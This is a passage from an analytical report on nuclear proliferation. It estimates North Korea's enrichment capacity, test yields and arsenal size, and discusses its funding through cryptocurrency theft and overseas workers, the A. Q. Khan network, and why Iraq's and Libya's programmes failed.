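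The engineers gave its capacity as 8,000 SWU a year, with 0.27 per cent U-235 left in the waste. They said it was making fuel for a new power reactor, at 3.5 per cent. If they rearranged the cascades to make uranium at 90 per cent instead, each kilogram would take about 202 SWU by the standard formula:

$$\frac{8{,}000\ \text{SWU per year}}{202\ \text{SWU per kg}} \approx 40\ \text{kg of HEU per year}$$

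Hecker arrived at the same figure. It is close to what South Africa's Y-Plant averaged, from a building little more than 100 metres long.

His hosts also claimed to have built the plant in eighteen months without foreign help. Iran had needed about twenty years to reach a similar stage, and Hecker suspected that a plant of equal or greater size existed somewhere else. The usual candidate is Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. The Diplomat, an online magazine, publicly identified it as a covert enrichment site in July 2018. American officials reportedly thought it could produce twice as much as the hall at Yongbyon, while some outside analysts estimated only a fifth more. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) notes that the IAEA reported enrichment under way at both sites in March 2026. The public evidence does not settle when Kangson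 started, but if it was already running in the mid-2000s, the CIA's 2002 forecast was better than its critics thought.

### Six tests

North Korea conducted all its nuclear tests in tunnels at Punggye-ri. The table gives approximate ranges for the energy they released, in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
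|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1 or less |
| 25 May 2009 | 2 to 5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 6 to 16 |
| 6 January 2016 | 7 to 16 |
| 9 September 2016 | 15 to 25 |
| 3 September 2017 | 50 to 250 |

Seismologists estimate the yield of a nuclear test from the size of the tremor, but the result also depends on the rock and the depth of the tunnel, which outsiders do not know exactly. For the 2017 test, a South Korean agency estimated 50 kilotons and a Norwegian institute estimated 250.

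North Korea's first nuclear test produced such a small explosion that it probably partly failed. North Korea called the fourth a hydrogen bomb, a weapon in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of light atoms, but the yield was far too low for a successful full-scale one. It said the same of the sixth, which was large enough to make the claim believable. North Korea would have found it very difficult to make this progress without testing. South Africa had managed without tests because it chose the simplest design.

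North Korea began talks with five other countries, including China and the United States, in 2003, and diplomacy continued between its early tests. As part of those talks, it shut down the small reactor in July 2007 and blew up the cooling tower the next year. In April 2009, after international criticism of a rocket launch, it threw out the inspectors again and reprocessed the remaining fuel.

### Did the Agreed Framework buy time or cover?

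Critics of the agreement said in 1994 that the United States was paying North Korea to stop something it should never have started, and that others would copy it. The uranium programme strengthened their argument, because North Korea had been learning to build centrifuges while inspectors watched an idle reactor and foreign oil helped its government through a desperate decade.

Defenders of the agreement can point to the plutonium it kept North Korea from making. The 50-megawatt reactor was due for completion in 1995, and Fischer gives its output as 40 to 50 kilograms a year. Had it run from 1996 to the end of 2002 at the lower rate, it would have made about 280 kilograms. Hecker estimated North Korea's whole stock in 2010 at 24 to 42 kilograms, enough for four to eight simple bombs. Construction might well have run late, but even half of that output would have been several times the real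 stock. The effect also outlasted the agreement, because eight years of neglect had left the reactor beyond repair. In 2010 Hecker saw cranes taking it apart.

It is fair to say that the deal gave North Korea cover for its centrifuges, but it is hard to see how refusing it would have exposed them. Without the deal, inspectors would have had no more access to the rest of the country and probably none to Yongbyon. North Korea made no plutonium for eight years under the agreement, which cost much less than the war the Pentagon had been planning for. The agreement did not end the programme, and by 2002 neither government was doing much to move beyond the freeze.

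### Why detection did not lead to prevention

Pressure would have carried the least risk in the late 1980s, because North Korea then had little or no separated plutonium. But the US government was preoccupied with the collapse of Soviet power, and a former official later described its attitude to the reactor as "an avoidance of reality". By the time it focused on the problem, it had no attractive options.

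The threat to Seoul ruled out force more than once. *Engaging North Korea* (Wampler, 2017) shows that George H. W. Bush's defence secretary, Dick Cheney, told allies in 1991 not even to discuss military measures, though he was then worried that such talk would spoil the diplomacy. After the crisis of 1994, the next serious planning came under George W. Bush. Lawrence Wilkerson, then a State Department official, recalls in The Diplomat's *How North Korea Deterred an American Invasion in 2002* (2024) that an air force general lost his enthusiasm for an attack on North Korea once he considered the casualties, which he put at 100,000. This is one man's memory, but it agrees with the earlier estimates. A strike was also becoming less useful. In 1994 nearly everything worth bombing was at Yongbyon, but once North Korea had separated the plutonium and built centrifuges, nobody could be sure where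 the targets were.

China weakened the economic pressure on North Korea. American officials admitted in the early 1990s that they did not fully understand China's motives, but they thought it unlikely to do anything that might endanger the North Korean government. China's abstention in the Security Council in 1993 was consistent with that view. The Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in October 2006, after the first test and 22 years after the CIA's warning about the reactor. Goods still got through after that. Hecker cites research on North Korea's purchases for its enrichment plant that pointed to trading companies in China.

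Earlier sanctions might not have worked either. A South Korean official told the American ambassador in 1991 that North Korean officers were walking to work for lack of petrol, and he expected continued pressure to force the country to open up. Its economy then got much worse and famine followed, but the government kept the programme. American intelligence had predicted in December 1991 that sanctions would not make North Korea give up its weapons, and that forecast has held up well.

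Changes in American policy also contributed. In the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, Leon Sigal argues that the United States tried coercion from 1991 and failed, then tried cooperation in 1994 and succeeded. In October 2000 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, was in Pyongyang for talks with Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son and successor. Fifteen months later President Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil". According to NTI, that speech made North Korean officials reluctant to allow the inspections the agreement required, and they doubted they would ever get their reactors. This helps explain why the freeze ended when it did, but not why North Korea wanted the bomb, since it had started a test site in the 1980s and given inspectors a false account in 1992, before the United States had made any promise to break.

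In the 1970s the United States found out early that Taiwan and South Korea were working towards nuclear weapons, and Froscher writes that it quickly shut both programmes down. Both governments depended on American protection and could not risk losing it. North Korea depended on China, which cared more about its neighbour's survival than about its disarmament.

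## How large is North Korea's arsenal now, and what pays for it?

North Korea has about 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material for at least 90 more, according to the Stockholm institute's 2026 estimate, cited in Straight Arrow News' *Analysts uncovered North Korea’s largest nuclear expansion yet*. In November 2025, an analyst at a South Korean defence institute put the arsenal at 127 to 150 weapons. Much of the gap arises because the figure of 60 covers only finished warheads, while the South Korean figure is close to the number North Korea could have built by now.

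No outsider has counted North Korea's nuclear weapons. The IAEA lost its access in 2009 and now relies on satellite images and on photographs that North Korean state media publish. Those photographs became much more informative after 2024, because Kim Jong Un, the country's leader since 2011, began touring enrichment plants with a photographer. Kim's talks with President Trump broke down in 2019. In February 2026 he told a party congress that North Korea's nuclear status was "permanently fixed" (Davenport 2026, *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*), and the congress planned for more weapons.

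### What the plants produce

The small reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's source of plutonium since the 1980s, is still in use. In November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that the reactor was probably in its seventh operating cycle, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The operators reprocess the fuel after each cycle, and by August the IAEA had seen signs that they had finished a round of reprocessing, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). An old American estimate puts the reactor's output at about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

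North Korea is expanding its uranium production much faster. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*, the IAEA's report of 28 August found signs that an annex at Kangson, the enrichment site outside Pyongyang, had started operating in January. The IAEA also identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon by comparing published photographs of Kim's tour in June with satellite images taken during the building's construction. The plant has centrifuges on two floors and room for up to 28 cascades.

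In mid-September builders began another extension, this time to the older Yongbyon plant. They had finished the outside by late October, but Grossi did not say what was inside. His November statement mentioned only Kangson and Yongbyon, but there may be other enrichment sites. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists a suspected plant at Kusong, and ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) notes that a South Korean minister said in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were running every day.

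Lair and Lewis (2025), in *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, estimated how much HEU for weapons each known hall could produce if it made nothing else. They wrote before the new Yongbyon building was finished and gave three scenarios for it. The table uses the middle scenario, which has the same number of cascades as the IAEA later estimated.

| Hall | Completed | Cascades | Centrifuges | HEU (kg a year) |
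|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2003 | 24 | 3,936 | 73 |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 16 | 2,624 | 49 |
| Yongbyon, annex | 2022 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 12 | 1,968 | 37 |
| Yongbyon, new building | 2026 | 28 | 4,592 | 85 |

Together these halls could make nearly 320 kilograms a year, about seven times what South Africa's Y-Plant averaged.

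### From a building to a warhead

Analysts get from a roof in a satellite image to a number of weapons by a chain of multiplications and divisions. The size of the hall limits the number of cascades. Lair and Lewis put 164 centrifuges in each cascade, credit each machine with 4 SWU a year, and allow about 215 SWU for a kilogram of HEU. 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) implies about 25 kilograms of HEU per weapon. For the new building at Yongbyon, this gives:

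$$28 \times 164 \times 4 \approx 18{,}400\ \text{SWU a year}$$

$$\frac{18{,}400}{215} \approx 85\ \text{kg of HEU a year} \qquad\qquad \frac{85}{25} \approx 3.4\ \text{weapons a year}$$

Several kinds of evidence support the figure of 4 SWU per machine. North Korean scientists have claimed it, and it is consistent with the Pakistani centrifuge that A. Q. Khan supplied, a copy of a European design. Customs data on parts that North Korea imported in the early 2000s also support it. In 2010, Hecker's hosts claimed 8,000 SWU for 2,000 machines, which gives the same figure. But this evidence concerns the older model. State media said the new plant uses "more sophisticated technologies", as Davenport (2026) reports in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, but outsiders cannot test that claim.

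The number of machines in the older halls is better established. VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify arms agreements, compared Kim's photographs with satellite images and built three-dimensional models of the halls. Its analysts also used the repeating reflections on the casings to count the machines in each column. They estimated that there were about 10,500 working centrifuges in Kangson's main hall and three halls at Yongbyon. Lair and Lewis put the figure at 10,496 for the same four halls. However, the two groups relied on many of the same photographs, and North Korea chose what to photograph.

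Estimates of the number of centrifuges in the new building differ by a factor of two. Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC* summarises an analysis that found about 9,184, enough to produce 160 kilograms of HEU a year. That analysis also puts the number of cascades at 28, so it must assume 328 centrifuges in each, exactly twice as many as Lair and Lewis. The photographs from Kim's tour did not settle the disagreement. After they appeared, another expert, cited by 38 North, counted some 4,600 centrifuges. The IAEA said it could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains, how well they perform or how much of the time they run.

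38 North pairs the smaller count of 4,600 centrifuges with a different expert's estimate of 100 to 200 kilograms of enriched uranium a year. At 4 SWU each, that many centrifuges would make about 85 kilograms. To make 200, each would need more than twice the old model's output. The upper half of the range therefore depends on VERTIC's larger count or on a much better centrifuge.

Kim said in June that capacity for making weapons material had "more than doubled" in five years. The table's figures make this only just plausible. The halls completed by 2020 had 52 cascades, and all the known halls now have 104, including those in the new building, which North Korea was still fitting out in the spring of 2026. VERTIC's count would mean that capacity had grown to well over double. On either count, Kim was probably including machines that had not yet produced much.

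VERTIC puts the country's total capacity at about 375 kilograms of HEU a year, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) converts to 90,900 SWU. That is 242 SWU per kilogram, more than Lair and Lewis allow. Partly for this reason, and partly because VERTIC credits the older sites with slightly less capacity, the two groups' totals, 375 kilograms and nearly 320, are much closer than their estimates for the new building. South Korean intelligence had earlier estimated 200 to 240 kilograms from 10,000 to 12,000 machines, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korea assesses North Korea’s newly unveiled HEU facility*. Grossi was more cautious about the expansion, saying in Seoul in April that he expected a "significant increase" but that the amount was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

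These figures are all for capacity, and actual output could be lower. Centrifuges break down, and some may be making low-enriched fuel for the light-water reactor that has been running at Yongbyon since April 2026, or for a future nuclear submarine. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* also notes that the cascades in the photographs are arranged as they normally would be to make reactor fuel. North Korea could still reach weapons grade by passing the product through such cascades again, or by finishing the work in cascades it has not shown.

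### Why the warhead counts differ

To estimate the arsenal's size, analysts need to know how much fissile material North Korea has accumulated, how much it puts into each weapon and how many weapons it has assembled.

VERTIC estimates that North Korea could have produced 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes of HEU by the end of 2025. Its previous estimate, for the end of 2023, was 280 kilograms to 2.1 tonnes. The low end rose by about 1.5 tonnes, several times what the known plants could have made in those two years. It rose mostly because the photographs allowed VERTIC to drop its lower-production scenarios.

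When Kangson began operating is one of the largest remaining unknowns. Lair and Lewis date the completion of the main hall to 2003, but the centrifuges may have started later. At 73 kilograms a year, if they started ten years later, the estimated stock would be 730 kilograms smaller, equivalent to 29 weapons at 25 kilograms each.

The amount of fissile material in each weapon matters just as much, and it depends on designs that North Korea keeps secret. The table shows both ends of VERTIC's range divided by four current estimates of that amount.

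| HEU per weapon | Weapons from 1.8 tonnes | Weapons from 2.6 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg (the lowest that South Korean intelligence's figures imply) | 90 | 130 |
| 25 kg (38 North) | 72 | 104 |
| 28 kg (the IAEA's significant quantity, at 90 per cent enrichment) | 64 | 93 |
| 42 kg (Space War) | 43 | 62 |

The last row is probably a mistake. Space War attributes the figure of 42 kilograms per bomb to the IAEA and concludes that two tonnes would make about 47 bombs. But the agency's threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which comes to 42 kilograms of uranium only at 60 per cent enrichment. Iran enriched to that level, so somebody seems to have applied the Iranian figure to North Korea.

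The high South Korean estimate comes from Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA). *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports that his total includes 115 to 131 uranium weapons and 15 to 19 plutonium ones. At 20 kilograms of HEU each, the uranium weapons would need 2.3 to 2.6 tonnes. That number of weapons is possible if the HEU stock is near the top of VERTIC's range, the designs use HEU sparingly, and North Korea has turned practically all of its HEU into weapons.

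The Stockholm institute does not assume this. It estimates that North Korea has 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 90 more, a total of at least 150, which is the top of Lee's range. The two estimates therefore roughly match on how many warheads North Korea could have built, but differ on how much of the material is still stored as metal or gas.

In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still citing an older estimate that North Korea had material for up to 90 warheads and had assembled about 50. The increase from 90 to 150 mostly reflects experts' revised estimates of what North Korea already had. New production cannot explain it, because the halls in use before this year could make only about 200 kilograms of material a year, enough for eight weapons at 25 kilograms each.

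Outsiders have very little evidence about how many warheads North Korea has assembled. The Federation of American Scientists also estimated about 60 in March 2026, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda work on both estimates. In 1984 South Africa had enough HEU for three or four weapons but no approved weapon, so a uranium stockpile should not be equated with finished bombs. North Korea has tested six devices and has had much longer to practise, so it is less likely to face a similar bottleneck. Sixty is a reasonable central figure for finished warheads, though the true number could be well above or below it.

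Lee expects around 200 weapons by 2030 and more than 400 by 2040. The present plants could comfortably meet the first forecast, since VERTIC's figure of 375 kilograms of uranium a year would be enough for 15 weapons at 25 kilograms each. Meeting the second would take about 20 weapons a year throughout the 2030s, which would require more centrifuges or less uranium per weapon.

Most of these warheads could not reach the United States. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2025 estimate by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the country had ten or fewer intercontinental missiles and might have 50 by 2035. North Korea has many more short- and medium-range missiles, which can strike South Korea and Japan. Jeon Gyeong-ju, another KIDA researcher, said in 2025 that North Korea had built what looked like a force able to fight a limited nuclear war, but that its underlying systems still needed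 a lot of work.

### Stolen cryptocurrency and hired-out programmers

On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole some $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (The Korea Times, 2026) calls it the biggest such theft in history. Within days the FBI blamed North Korea, naming a group it calls TraderTraitor, and Binance agreed. The thieves spent the first days splitting and swapping the money in thousands of apparently automated transactions (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). The FBI saw them converting most of it into Ethereum, a widely traded cryptocurrency (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

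Owners of stolen cryptocurrency can sometimes get it back, because transactions are public and exchanges can refuse to release the funds. Cryptocurrency platforms froze about $2.7 billion after the theft, which left around $3.6 billion beyond the authorities' reach. Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that the US Justice Department announced on 12 November that it had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen funds.

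The $3.6 billion in stolen Ethereum is a large sum by the standards of earlier thefts. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that North Korean hackers took about $2 billion in 2025 and $6.75 billion in total up to then. But North Korea cannot spend stolen Ethereum like cash. It has to find people willing to exchange it for dollars or Chinese yuan, they charge for the risk, and investigators may freeze some of the rest along the way. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of the stolen money reaches Pyongyang.

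Theft and remote programming both suit a country under sanctions because neither requires moving goods across a border. Thousands of North Koreans, many of them living in China and Russia, take software jobs with foreign companies under false or borrowed identities and hand most of their pay to the state. In March 2024 a panel of experts that monitored sanctions for the UN Security Council estimated that this work earned $250 million to $600 million a year. This is much less than the hackers took in 2025, but it arrives as ordinary wages, which are easier to spend and harder to recognise as North Korean. Some of the workers also copy their employers' data or give thieves access.

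The panel also relayed one government's estimate that cyber operations paid for 40 per cent of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this, because North Korea publishes no usable accounts and stolen money spent on fuel for the army frees other money for centrifuges. The estimate is better evidence of how important governments think the thefts are than of how North Korea spent the money.

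### Russia and China

Russia needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and North Korea had large stocks in Soviet calibres. In May 2025 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan, reported that North Korea had sent Russia millions of artillery and rocket rounds and at least 100 ballistic missiles. It had also sent more than 11,000 soldiers in 2024 and several thousand more in early 2025.

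Olena Guseinova, a researcher in Seoul, estimated in 2024 that the arms sent to Russia were worth up to $5.5 billion, and that troops could bring in as much as $572 million a year. These estimates of value do not show what Russia actually paid. Neither government has published the terms, old shells may have sold for less than the market price, and Russia has paid partly in kind. According to the monitoring team, Russia delivered more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, over twice the yearly limit the Security Council had set for all suppliers together.

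Russian technology could matter more than Russian money. The commander of American forces in Korea testified in April 2025 that Russia was "expanding sharing of space, nuclear, and missile-applicable technology", according to the Congressional Research Service. His statement did not specify what Russia had handed over. Most of the enrichment halls date from before the war, so they owe little to recent Russian help. A nuclear submarine would be a better test of how much that help matters. Lee thinks North Korea would need at least ten years to develop a suitable reactor alone, but could do it sooner if Russia secretly provided designs or parts.

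Russia has also protected North Korea at the United Nations. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, which is why the eleven governments set up their own team. The Security Council's sanctions remain in force, but the Council no longer has its own investigators to document violations.

China keeps North Korea's economy going. It accounts for well over 90 per cent of the country's recorded trade, which Chinese customs put at about $2.2 billion in 2024. North Korea bought about five times as much from China as it sold there, because UN sanctions from 2017 ban its most valuable exports, including coal, textiles and seafood. It has to cover this deficit in foreign currency, probably with money from theft, wages from abroad, sales to Russia and smuggled coal, which does not appear in the customs figures. China also lets much of the smuggling and money-changing happen on its territory,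 and North Korea could buy very little with stolen cryptocurrency if China were unwilling to trade.

### What the weapons cost

KIDA estimated in 2022 that North Korea had spent $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion on nuclear development since the 1970s. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) put spending in 2023 at $856 million. Two years at ICAN's figure would exceed KIDA's upper estimate for the previous five decades.

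The estimates differ so much because they cover different things and use different methods. KIDA added up the likely cost of plants, materials and tests. ICAN started from a guess at the whole military budget and assumed that North Korea spends about the same share of it on nuclear forces, including missiles, as other nuclear states do. The missiles that North Korea launched in the first half of 2022 alone cost $400 million to $650 million by KIDA's estimate, a large fraction of what it thought the bombs had cost in half a century.

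Any total in dollars is also partly artificial, because the government sets engineers' wages, uses soldiers as builders and mines its own uranium. Western prices for the same work are therefore a poor measure of what North Korea gives up to do it. It needs a smaller amount of foreign currency to buy things it cannot make well, such as special steels, electronics and precision machine tools. No public estimate separates these purchases from the rest of the programme's spending.

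Even so, the sums are far enough apart for a rough comparison. The unfrozen $3.6 billion from Binance is more than twice KIDA's highest estimate of the cost of the entire nuclear programme up to 2022, and about four times ICAN's estimate for one year. If North Korea lost half of the money in laundering, and its nuclear forces cost twice ICAN's estimate, the rest would still pay for them for about a year.

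## Why did other smaller states succeed or fail?

Most of the states that considered building nuclear weapons never did, so studying only South Africa and North Korea, which both succeeded, would overstate a determined smaller state's chances. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. (One summary of the paper gives sixteen launches instead of seventeen, because the line between exploring and launching is blurred.) Excluding the five great powers, 26 smaller states explored a programme, about 12 launched one and five succeeded.

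In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, if India qualifies after a single test. Kennedy was describing what would happen if governments failed to act, but they did act. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) calls a similar belief, that nuclear power would spread the bomb, partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to adopt policies that prevented the spread.

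Many states also decided against building nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland looked into them in the 1950s and 1960s without committing themselves. States that seriously tried are better evidence of how hard it is to build a bomb. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) lists 17 of these. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average. Most experts predicted the opposite. Hymans quotes two veterans of the American programme who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society could get the bomb in under three years.

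The decline is less dramatic than it looks because five of the seven early projects belonged to great powers. Among smaller states, two out of two projects succeeded before 1970 and three out of ten afterwards. The average of 17 years comes from only three projects, which by Hymans's dates took 5 years (South Africa), 18 (Pakistan) and 29 (North Korea). Still, seven failures to date in ten attempts is strong evidence that the bomb did not become easy to build.

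### Israel, India and Pakistan

The other three successes relied on foreign technology. In 1957 France agreed to build a reactor for Israel at Dimona, and French companies also helped with the underground plant that separates its plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Canada and the United States had supplied these for peaceful purposes, and India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had built its own reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, and Hymans notes that it was the only state on his list that already had separated fissile material when its weapons programme began.

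India's test made this route much harder for others. The main exporting countries agreed on common rules for nuclear sales, and in 1978 France, under American pressure, backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant. By then Pakistan was working on enrichment with stolen designs.

### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. Khan helped translate documents about Urenco's centrifuges, which gave him access to the designs and the names of the companies that made the parts. He took copies to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and was soon running an enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

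Pakistan could not yet make many of the parts the designs required, so Khan bought them through a network of mostly European suppliers. Kelley considers this a very important part of what Khan did for Pakistan. Export controls covered complete centrifuges better than parts, so Khan's buyers ordered parts separately and often gave false reasons for wanting them. Engineers at Kahuta gradually learned to make the centrifuges themselves.

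Khan then used the network to sell. Pakistan was replacing its early centrifuges with a better model, so he had old machines to dispose of. Middlemen in Dubai handled orders and shipping, a factory in Malaysia made thousands of parts, and workshops in Turkey and South Africa made others. Kelley suspects that South Africa's former weapons engineers may have contributed too. In 1993 Circle was making magnets of a type used in centrifuges, and its staff were looking for new work.

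| Customer | What the network supplied | What the customer achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Drawings and some parts from 1987; in the mid-1990s, parts for about 500 centrifuges and drawings of the later model | Enriched uranium from 2006, and reached 60 per cent in 2021 |
| North Korea | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf | Showed visitors a plant with a claimed 2,000 centrifuges in 2010 |
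| Libya | From 1997, 20 complete centrifuges, parts for about 200 more, and part of an order for 10,000 of the later model | Never enriched any uranium |

Libya was the most ambitious customer. It wanted a complete enrichment plant, and Khan also supplied drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon. If each of the 10,000 centrifuges had produced 4 SWU a year, as analysts assume for North Korea's, and each kilogram of HEU took 215 SWU, the plant could have made:

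$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 4}{215} \approx 186\ \text{kg of HEU a year}$$

That would be enough for about seven weapons a year at 25 kilograms each. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain, and in December he gave up the programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan's government denied any part in the sales, and it is still unclear how much its generals knew.

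Khan sold similar technology to three countries with very different results. In *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2018), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that the Libyans felt cheated because they had received old equipment that they struggled to run. But she thinks their main problem was a lack of skills and resources at home. Pakistan and North Korea had engineers who could copy a machine, repair it and build thousands more.

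### Why Iraq and Libya got so little for their money

Hymans blames most of the later failures on political interference. Keeping a large enrichment plant running for months takes careful work by many people. In his view, scientists do this well when they have enough resources, control their own work and believe in the project, usually out of national pride. Leaders who give arbitrary orders or play favourites destroy that commitment. He expects such interference mostly in states he calls neo-patrimonial, where careers depend on the ruler's favour, and less where established rules and professional institutions restrain the leader.

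He reached this view partly by ruling out other explanations. Inexperience cannot explain the slowdown, because most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before starting their weapons programmes, while the first nuclear powers had to invent the field. Weak commitment from leaders does not always stop a programme either. Several French prime ministers tried to set aside the 1954 decision to build a bomb, but France still tested one within six years.

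Libya's programme was badly run. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who often did not come to work but were hard to replace, because the government had trained so few. They left some expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unstable power supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor. The scientists spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges and produced none. But this looks more like neglect than interference. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s, so he had nobody to run the programme properly or tell him how badly it was going.

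Iraq had more money, better scientists and a much larger programme. In 1985 its leading scientists promised Saddam Hussein a breakthrough by 1990. Two years later they could see they would miss the deadline, and blamed an agency run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, and he broke Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad by buying equipment from Germany and elsewhere. The programme was making some progress when Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The war that followed exposed it, and inspectors dismantled what was left.

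Scholars disagree about how close Iraq came to building nuclear weapons. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that the project was "a debacle", in which insecure scientists split into factions and cared more about appearing to make progress than about making it. Braut-Hegghammer agrees about the infighting but thinks Iraq would most likely have had weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

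They also disagree about the cause. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer writes that neither leader closely supervised his programme. Iraqi scientists hid failures from Saddam, who knew he was not getting the full story but had no means of checking. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book with his reply, the political scientist Gaurav Kampani similarly points out that Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, when they achieved so little. Kampani blames their chief, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who restricted contact between teams and insisted on his own variant of an enrichment method that the United States had already made to work. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and industry. Kampani doubts that Saddam's style of rule was enough to wreck a big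 technical project, because Iraq succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

Hymans replied that weak institutions make bad management likely but not certain. He accepted that the worst interference came only with Kamil, though he thought Saddam had intimidated the scientists all along. That is a reasonable defence of the general theory, but it implies that Iraq lost its first six years for some other reason. Braut-Hegghammer's explanation fits both countries better. A ruler who weakens the state to protect himself ends up with no one who can plan a complicated project, check its results or replace the people who are failing.

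Kelley, who inspected both the Iraqi and South African programmes, writes that South Africa "achieved far more with its meagre resources" than Iraq did by giving its scientists unlimited funding. This is good evidence that money was not the deciding factor. It is weaker evidence that good management was, because Kelley also says the South African programme suffered from poor communication and unclear goals, and South Africa had a head start in foreign-trained engineers and uranium mining.

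### A dictatorship that succeeded

North Korea is hard to reconcile with the view that personal rule ruins nuclear programmes. Hymans can point out that its programme was very slow. He counts 29 years from its start in 1980 to the 2009 test, because he considers the 2006 test a failure. But in 2013 he endorsed "a healthy skepticism" about whether states like North Korea and Pakistan could soon expand or improve their arsenals. North Korea has since carried out much larger tests and expanded its arsenal, which counts against his skepticism.

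Braut-Hegghammer gives three reasons for North Korea's success: Kim Jong Un made nuclear weapons his top priority, he protected scientists from his purges and tolerated their failures, and the country had learned to make things for itself. Gaddafi and Saddam had both put other aims first. But North Korea had already tested two devices and built an enrichment plant before Kim came to power, so his policies may explain the later tests and the missiles, but not how his father got the bomb.

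Self-reliance is the more convincing of her reasons, because it dates from the 1960s, when China cut back its support and North Korea began to build up its own nuclear expertise. Libya, by contrast, tried to buy what it could not make. Iraq is a partial exception, since Saddam told his scientists to use methods they could master without foreign help. They made slow progress for years, but by 1990 Iraq lacked the time to finish. In Mao's China, according to Hymans, General Nie Rongzhen shielded the nuclear scientists from political interference. A dictatorship can evidently protect an important project from such interference, so the type of government is a poor guide to whether a programme will succeed.

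### Attack

38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that North Korea succeeded because South Korea was never willing to risk war to stop it, whereas Israel was willing to risk war to stop Iraq, Syria and Iran. According to the article, South Korean President Kim Young-sam pleaded with Washington in 1994 not to bomb Yongbyon, and fourteen years later privately regretted having done so. The article acknowledges that North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, while Israel's enemies were mostly farther away.

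Attacks on nuclear facilities have had mixed results. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Braut-Hegghammer finds that Saddam became more determined afterwards, and Hymans dates Iraq's dedicated weapons project to 1982. The attack therefore ended one possible route to plutonium but helped start a secret effort to enrich uranium, which continued until the much larger war of 1991 stopped it.

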